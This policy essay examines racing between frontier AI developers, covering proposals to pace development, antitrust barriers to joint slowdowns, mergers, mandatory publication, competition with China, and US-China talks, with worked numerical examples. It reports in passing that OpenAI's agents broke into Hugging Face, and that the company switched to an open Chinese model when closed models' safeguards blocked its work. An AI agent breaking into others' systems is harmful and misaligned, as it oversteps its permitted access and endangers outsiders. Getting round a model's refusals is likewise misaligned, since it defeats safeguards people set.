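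None of these models lets rivals observe each other's safety effort, although that is much of what a published safety framework is meant to reveal. The earlier example of two developers that could each spend a month on extra testing suggests this information would help. A developer that skips the tests gains $150 million on each release instead of $60 million, until its rival notices and stops testing too. After that, it forgoes the $60 million on every release. If the rival notices after one release, the extra gain is gone after two more. If the rival takes three releases to notice, the cheater stays ahead for another four. Prompt, verified reports of safety effort could therefore help developers hold each other to precautions, but only those that protect their own businesses as well as strangers.

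## Agreements between rivals, the number of developers and competition law

Developers that can check each other's precautions could also agree on how fast to go. Such an agreement would directly reduce the contest effect, because a developer would not lose customers to rivals that slowed down with it. But it would also be a deal between competitors to improve their products more slowly, and competition law exists largely to stop such deals.

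### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
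3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei considered it urgent because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

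Other company heads quickly backed him. Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He now promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Hassabis also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

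Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a broken promise but cannot fine anyone. Amodei also called on governments to require this access at every frontier developer, which would answer part of the objection if penalties came with it.

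### What one developer can achieve alone

The second step needs rivals because one developer's restraint achieves little. Gan calculated what happens when one of three racing developers limits its research and the other two respond. All three start at 50% of their computing power, with a 75% chance of catastrophe:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit binds all three |
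|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In every row, the lone developer achieves less than a third of what a common rule would, and part of that comes from changes by its rivals. If the rivals had stayed at 50% in the last row, the chance would have fallen only to about 61%.

Rivals do not always slow down in response. When one developer slows, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. That makes the rival's business worth more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But it also brings the rival's odds closer to even, which is where a head start shifts them most, so speed pays better. Let Π be the prize, B the business that each developer keeps whoever wins, and N the number of developers. For a small slowdown in a level race, rivals slow down too if

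Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two developers, the rival slows down whatever the prize. With three, the prize must be more than three times the business each keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Gan sets it at exactly three times, so a small slowdown by one of three developers leaves the others' speed unchanged. A large one takes that developer out of the contest, and the hazard saving that each remaining rival demands for a month's delay falls from 8.25% to about 7.5%. Nobody has measured the prize, so a developer considering a modest slowdown cannot tell whether its rivals will follow or take advantage.

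A promise alone would not keep all three developers to the common rule's speed either. Each would still gain by going faster, unless someone could detect and punish the breach or, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the others could credibly threaten to race again.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. An agreement to limit the pace of development would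 be less restrictive but could be challenged on the same grounds.

Safety may not be a valid defence for an agreement between rivals to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction. But people who drive over a badly designed bridge are also outside the transaction, so the best reason to treat AI differently is the size of the possible harm.

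The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the slowdown. If each developer decides independently to stop work on a model that fails a danger test, there is no agreement to challenge. The risk is greater if each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose findings can halt work at several companies, and greatest if the developers make a formal pact with each other. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a slowdown effective also prove that an agreement exists.

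The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California on 18 September. They seek three times their losses and a court order against the alleged pact. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) summarises the alleged injury as harm to paid subscribers.

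The plaintiffs rely on the companies' own statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, but they do not say that the safety concerns are fake.

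An antitrust case would still require proof of an agreement to slow down. Praising a rival's essay may not amount to an agreement, and the work that OpenAI confirmed could have been joint safety research. American law also protects competitors that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The companies therefore face much less legal risk when they lobby for a limit on the pace of development than when they negotiate one among themselves.

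### The argument for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption from competition law need five premises:

1. The race endangers outsiders, and no developer can do much about it alone.
2. Developers would agree to slow down, and keep to it, if the law let them.
3. Competition law prevents or deters such agreements.
4. The government will not impose a limit itself in time.
5. Congress can write an exemption that covers safety and nothing else.

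The first premise has good support in theory, though the size of the danger is uncertain. The second is weaker, because the company heads gave up little by publicly supporting pacing, and a signatory that thought the danger small would have a strong reason to cheat.

The third is true of only some cooperation. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even joint safety testing. An analysis in Just Security reported that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let security researchers contact their counterparts at rivals. The official guidance on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, is no longer in force. The two federal competition agencies asked in February 2026 whether they should replace it, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center.

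Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether courts can already recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether antitrust agencies need to issue clearer guidance. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than that debate suggests. New guidance might be enough to protect shared tests and warnings, but it would give less protection to an agreement to limit the pace of development, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

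The fourth premise is a problem for supporters of an exemption. A law that set the limit itself would remove most of the legal problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon, and by November Amodei was proposing speed limits as part of legislation. An exemption would also require an act of Congress, so it is the better route only if Congress would be more willing to permit a slowdown than to order one.

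Congress has so far considered much narrower measures, and none of the proposals below would let developers agree on a speed of development. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to let AI developers share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

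Critics mostly attack the fifth premise. The companies had asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused developers of wanting the law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

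A made-up example shows why suspicion of agreements between rivals is reasonable. Suppose three developers could each spend $6 billion to upgrade their models sooner. Because all three would upgrade, each would bring in only $1 billion more in revenue, but customers would gain $20 billion more in value than they paid. An agreement to skip the upgrade would save the developers $15 billion in total and cost customers $20 billion, so society would lose $5 billion. If the upgrade also carried more than $5 billion of expected harm to outsiders, the same agreement would leave society better off. The developers would gain from the agreement in both cases, so their support for it is not evidence of how dangerous the upgrade is.

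Cooperation meant to reduce an external cost can also prolong it, if the companies agree that none of them will reduce it more than the others. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They would hold safety talks without an exemption, as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Existing law offers some ways to do that. Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Developers could share test methods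 and incident reports this way, with officials present and no discussion of prices or release dates. This would probably do more to increase safety effort than to slow development.

In Gan's model, developers use 45% of their computing power to serve customers when they race, and about 87% under a common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months. This suggests that a genuine limit on research would free chips for customers, at least at first. A cartel would restrict supply to raise prices, so Congress could use this difference to tell the two apart if it wanted to permit a speed limit. An exemption could require an outside body to set the limit and could forbid any agreement on prices, customers or the purchase of chips.

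### Would fewer developers be safer?

A merger ends the race between two developers without an agreement that has to be enforced. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation makes society better off in some circumstances, because it shifts resources from speed to safety. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three developers and 53% with two. A single developer would choose the same speed that the common rule sets, which carries a 6% chance of catastrophe.

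The usual objection to a merger is that it raises prices. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI at prices close to cost, and a merger raises prices by 20% and cuts use by 30%. Customers pay $14 billion more a year for what they still buy, but that money is a transfer to the developer's owners. The yearly loss to society is about $3 billion, which is the value of the use customers give up minus what it would have cost to provide. A merger that lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.3 percentage points would offset that loss. If the danger is anywhere near what Amodei fears, higher prices are a weak reason to keep the race going.

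Concentrated power is a better objection to having a sole developer. That developer could decide who may use the most capable AI models, and a government that relied on those models for defence would hesitate to block a release or impose a large fine. Customers could not leave for a more careful rival, so regulation would be the only restraint left, and it would be harder to enforce.

A sole developer's mistakes could also go unnoticed. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and outside evaluators learn what good practice looks like by comparing companies. But more developers make more mistakes. If each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does so is 27%. Having rivals is therefore useful when someone can notice and repair an error, but dangerous when the error can't be undone.

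Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitment devices can help. These penalize breaking a promise, for example by making a developer forfeit a deposit if it exceeds an agreed speed. The tax calculation based on Gan's model implies that a $1.5 trillion developer would gain about $40 billion by cheating by a month. The deposit would have to be at least that large for each month of cheating, or $80 billion if half of all breaches went undetected. Such large sums suggest that a private agreement would need to be backed by law.

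The cautious public project that they also see merit in would add a competitor, which by itself speeds up the race in Gan's model. The project would therefore be worthwhile only if it won safely or made private developers more careful. A slow, underfunded project would do neither. Anthropic's commitments of about $800 billion for computing power suggest how much a serious project would cost. The project would also give the power of a leading developer to the government that regulates the others.

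Competition law could instead make it easier for customers to switch developers. This would make the race less intense without removing a competitor, and the public would avoid the worst harms of a merger.

### If developers published every discovery

The most radical way to end the contest is to remove any reward for being ahead. Gan considers a rule under which every developer immediately publishes all it learns about making models more capable. Developers then reach each level of capability together, so a developer's research cannot improve its odds of winning the prize, and the contest effect disappears.

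The hazard externality disappears as well, which is less obvious. In the ordinary race among three developers, one that speeds itself up by a month gains the full benefit of arriving a month earlier and adds V/3 to the hazard, where V is the hazard that a month of haste by all three would add. If it must publish, the same effort also helps its two rivals, and in Gan's model it brings the shared arrival date forward by only a third of a month. The developer now gains a third of the benefit, r/3, where r is the value of arriving a month earlier, and still adds V/3. It stops when

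V/3 = r/3, so V = r

This is the same condition as under the common rule, so developers slow to the same speed without any official having to choose it.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short:

- **Delay.** A developer that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. With Gan's numbers, a three-month lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.25, so part of the contest returns.
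- **Private research.** Developers can hold back their best findings, which gives them a reason to speed up again. An inspector would have to prove that an unpublished discovery exists.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings reach developers abroad, an effect the model leaves out.

Criminals can also read published findings, and nobody can withdraw the findings once they are out. The rule would also have to bind every developer, because one that published alone would give away its lead. Gan's result is therefore more useful as an explanation of why developers feel pressure to race than as a policy.

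Gan's model also complicates the usual case for openness. David Lawrence, speaking to Lawfare as policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said open source had "some attractive characteristics" because it helps a market move quickly and lets more people take part. In Gan's model, complete openness slows the market down. Partial openness could easily speed it up by bringing in new rivals while letting the leaders keep their secrets.

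### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its leading members, shapes the rules to its own advantage. In August 2026, David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, referring to the state offices that issue driving licences in the US. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that some people in Silicon Valley see all regulation as a path to capture, while others see it as a limit on corporate power, and that the answer "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He added that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

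That reply is fair as it applies to small companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that new rules would require. A $50 million compliance bill is less than 0.1% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but half the annual revenue of a company with $100 million in revenue. Revenue thresholds, such as the $500 million in California's and New York's laws, largely solve this problem.

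Cheap open models are a more serious competitive threat to the leading developers than most start-ups are. Suppose a frontier developer charges $10 for work that a free model can do well enough for $1 in computing costs. A rule could require every capable model to have a developer who can monitor its users and withdraw it. This would be sensible if the model could help someone build a weapon, but it would also remove the $1 competitor. Because the frontier developer gains from the rule whether or not the danger is real, officials should apply it only where tests show a severe danger.

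Developers could also profit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. A limit that binds everyone equally preserves the leader's lead. This explains OpenAI's support less well, because OpenAI was behind, but a trailing developer may welcome a chance to spend less. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, wrote that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

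A sincerely worried developer might refuse to slow down alone because it would expect to achieve little, so refusing does not prove bad faith. The terms that companies ask for reveal more about their motives. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), objected that AI companies had sought immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and a federal override of state laws. A developer concerned mainly with the danger should accept a limit on the pace of development without a federal override, and should still support the limit after falling behind its rivals. It should also accept liability for harm to outsiders, which protects no company's market share.

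Developers' conduct after a slowdown would be better evidence of their motive. Safety would be the more likely motive if they moved the freed computing power into safety research and customer service, and profit if they cancelled chip orders and raised prices together. The lawsuit over the alleged pact could also provide evidence. The plaintiffs have so far cited no internal documents, but a judge who let the case proceed could order the companies to produce some, which could show whether they were discussing profit margins or failed safety tests.

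None of that would measure the danger itself, so officials need test results from evaluators who own no shares in the developers and receive no payment from them. In the example of the skipped upgrade, the agreement benefits society whenever the expected harm to outsiders exceeds $5 billion, even if all three developers signed it for the money.

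## Developers beyond a regulator's reach

Test results can tell officials how dangerous a model is, but officials can act only against developers they can reach. Opponents of regulation argue that a country that restrains its own developers simply hands the lead to another. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, collect examples, including Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The objection needs four premises:

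1. The rules slow domestic developers appreciably.
2. Foreign developers are close enough to overtake them.
3. Those foreign developers would be less careful.
4. Coming second is costly.

### Why a country might race

A model from the research organisation RAND shows how the objection could be right. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated path to AGI without knowing the other's choice. The country that arrives first gains A and the other gains B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c, for example from misuse or loss of control.

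Suppose, for illustration, that A is $10 trillion, B is $4 trillion, c is $1 trillion and x is 0.3. One country's expected payoffs, in trillions of dollars, are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Accelerate | 7.2 | 6.0 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 6.0, although both would get 7.0 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here whenever

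(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful, which is $1.2 trillion in the example. If c were $2 trillion, neither country would want to accelerate while the other was careful. But if both were already accelerating, neither would want to slow down alone, so the outcome would depend on what each expected the other to do.

A country that is careful while its rival accelerates loses $1.2 trillion and prevents no harm, because the model assumes that acceleration by one country is enough to impose the whole cost on both. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If acceleration by a second country added another $1.5 trillion to the cost, a country facing an accelerating rival would get $4.8 trillion by being careful and $4.5 trillion by accelerating, so the careful choice would be better even without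 an agreement.

The loss also depends on how much a rule slows the country that adopts it. A mild rule that left x at 0.48 would cost $120 billion, a tenth as much.

### How much of the lead a rule gives away

Many of the disputed rules, such as those requiring incident reports or insurance, would hardly delay a leading developer. Yet lobbyists invoked the race with China to support a ten-year ban on almost all state AI regulation, as Arbel and Tokson recount. The race is a much stronger objection to a limit on research or a year-long halt, which are meant to slow developers down.

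In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. A delay of a few weeks would therefore leave American developers ahead. A longer delay might not, depending on how much their rivals rely on copying them. OpenAI's o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, came out in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. This episode shows that the gap is short, but also that DeepSeek was using an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work.

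Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Suppose American developers lead by six months and a rule delays them by three. If Chinese progress is independent, the lead shrinks to three months. If each month of American delay slows Chinese developers by half a month because they have less to copy, the lead shrinks to four and a half months. A 12-month halt would eliminate the lead in either case, although Chinese developers would have nobody to copy once they had caught up.

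A government that worries about its lead can also protect it with chip controls while regulating its own developers. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he was defending the government's policy. Chip controls also become less reliable as algorithms improve.

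The evidence on whether Chinese developers would be less careful is mixed. Bessent called their models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. But the best-documented break-ins by developers' own agents in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. China also requires security assessments of public chatbots, although these focus largely on political content.

A safety rule can lower the overall risk of catastrophe even if it makes a much less careful rival more likely to win. Suppose an AGI from unregulated American developers would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, one built under a safety rule 4%, and a Chinese one 15%, and that only the winner's care affects the risk. If China has a 10% chance of winning without the rule, the overall risk is 10.5%. If the rule raises China's chance to 30%, the overall risk falls to 7.3%. The rule would increase the overall risk only if it raised China's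 chance of winning above about 59%.

### What second place costs

Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest with China has no finish line and so is not a race. The United States won the space race by putting people on the Moon, but a country that builds a better AI model leads only until someone builds the next one. Customers switch easily between models, and many care about price and speed as much as intelligence. A military lead would last only if the leading country used it to disable its rival permanently, which would mean a war that few advocates of racing openly propose.

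They concede that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs.

AI that improves itself is a harder case for them, because a small lead could then grow. They reply that returns to research usually diminish and that chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. That may be right in the long run, but a lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months, agents in a country six months behind can complete tasks about 35% as long as the leader's. If AI researchers shortened the doubling time to two months, the figure would be 12.5%.

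Coming second therefore seems to be a modest economic disadvantage, but it could be a large military one during a period of rapid automated research. Abraham and colleagues also consider that coming second could be an advantage, since a follower can adopt what the leader paid to discover. In their model, this would remove the reason to race.

Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own. This is plausible if the danger is large enough that each country would be careful as long as it expected the other to be. It is less convincing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would accelerate even if it trusted its rival to be careful.

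### Leakage and the place where a rule applies

Leakage occurs when a regulated activity moves to places or developers that the rule does not reach. Suppose a tax on training stops four dangerous training runs at home, but foreign developers carry out one extra run for customers who switch to them. The leakage rate is then 25%, and the tax reduces the total danger as long as a foreign run is less than four times as dangerous as a domestic one. In general, a rule increases the total danger only if the leakage rate multiplied by the relative danger of foreign activity exceeds one.

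Developers can also move. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative companies tend to go where marginal tax rates are lower. A frontier developer cannot quickly move a data centre, but it can build the next one elsewhere. A government can reduce this leakage by applying its rules to all developers based in the country, wherever they train their models. However, a developer might then move its headquarters too.

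Now take a foreign developer that trains its model abroad and earns $500 million a year from customers in the regulating country. It would fare differently under each instrument:

| Instrument | What happens to the foreign developer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on training | Pays nothing and may gain customers | High |
| Safety standard for training | Need not comply | High |
| Subsidy for domestic safety research | Receives nothing but can use published results | Little or none |
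| Token tax of 10% | Owes up to $50 million a year | Low |
| Condition of market access | Must meet the condition or give up the $500 million | Low |
| Product liability | Owes damages to victims in the country | Low, if victims can collect |

Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax partly because it applies where customers are billed, so a developer gains nothing by running its model in a low-tax country. A foreign developer pays the same rate as domestic developers, but the tax gives none of them a reason to be careful.

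A country can require safety measures directly as a condition of selling in its market, as the EU's AI Act does. If the foreign developer makes $150 million a year in profit there, it will accept measures that cost $100 million a year but not ones that cost $200 million. A country with a large market can therefore require more than a country with a small one. The measures may also protect people elsewhere, because a developer that has made its model safer for one market will often find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere.

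Under product liability law, a court can order a foreign developer to compensate victims, but they may be unable to collect if the developer keeps its assets at home and its own country's courts refuse to enforce the order. The regulating country could require sellers to carry insurance from a local insurer, which would set the premium and pay the victims.

A government can also extend a training tax to foreign models sold in its market. If a domestic developer pays $90 million in tax on a model, the government could charge a foreign developer $90 million to sell an equivalent one there. Officials would need to know how much computing power the foreign developer had used, and the charge would not apply to sales in other countries.

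Foreign governments may treat any of these measures as protectionism. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that smaller countries act together to resist such pressure. China launched its own coalition, a 29-country AI organisation, in July. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

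Rules that apply where a model is used keep customers from escaping regulation by buying abroad, but they leave a larger gap in protection against foreign models. A criminal abroad can use a foreign model to attack a hospital in the regulating country, even if nobody sells the model there. The model could also break into the hospital's computers while its developer is still testing it.

### Models that anyone can download

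Suppose the foreign developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and charges nothing. Users can run the model on their own computers, so there are no billed tokens to tax. The government has no sale to forbid and cannot recall the copies. A victim can still sue, but a developer with no business in the country has little to lose there.

Officials can regulate some of the companies between the developer and its users. They can hold cloud companies and websites responsible for the models they host, and require a local business that builds a product on the free model to meet the duties the model's developer ignored. These rules would cover most legitimate use but do much less to stop criminals. If the model runs on a server that rents for $30 an hour, 48 hours of use costs $1,440, and the renter can choose a cloud company in a country that doesn't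 require checks on customers.

Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models an unsolved problem for their tax. They propose research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how its owner uses it. The register could help officials find a company with thousands of chips but would be far less useful for finding someone who needs only one server.

Domestic safeguards can still delay misuse. If they prevent $100 million of damage a month and an equally capable free model takes six months to appear, they prevent $600 million in total. They prevent more if hospitals and software companies use those months to repair weaknesses that the free model could exploit. Once that model is available, limiting the damage depends mostly on resilience to misuse.

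A government can also delay the free model by requiring domestic developers to guard their weights and detect distillation. The objection that regulation helps foreign rivals does not apply to these rules, because they help domestic developers keep their lead.

A ban on open models would also have drawbacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave this account to the Security Council, according to Roytburg. His company depends on open models, so he has an interest in defending them, but the incident shows that they can protect outsiders as well as endanger them.

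### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

A country's rules can't make a foreign developer train its models carefully if the developer doesn't need access to that country's market. Only the developer's own government can do that, which is why talks between Washington and Beijing matter.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that in September they agreed in writing on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents.

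The White House announced the same two steps but did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

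The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That day, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

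Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. No written statement sets a common safety standard, limits the speed of development or lets either country inspect the other's developers.

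The lack of inspection is the most serious gap, as a repeated version of RAND's model shows. In this version, AGI may arrive in any year, and each country responds to a breach by accelerating permanently. Suppose the chance of arrival is 50% a year, and care and acceleration pay equally well until then. With the earlier figures, a country that cheats for n years before its rival notices gains (1 − 0.5ⁿ) × $1.2 trillion but takes on the $1 trillion expected cost of a race. The gain is $600 billion if the rival notices after one year, $900 billion after two and $1.05 trillion after three. Mutual care is therefore stable with a two-year delay in detection but not with a three-year one.

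The incident channel would do little to shorten that delay, because it relies on each country to report its own incidents. The exchange of testing methods could reduce the incentive to cheat. If both governments concluded from tests that racing would cost each of them $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, neither would gain by cheating on a careful rival, even if the rival never noticed.
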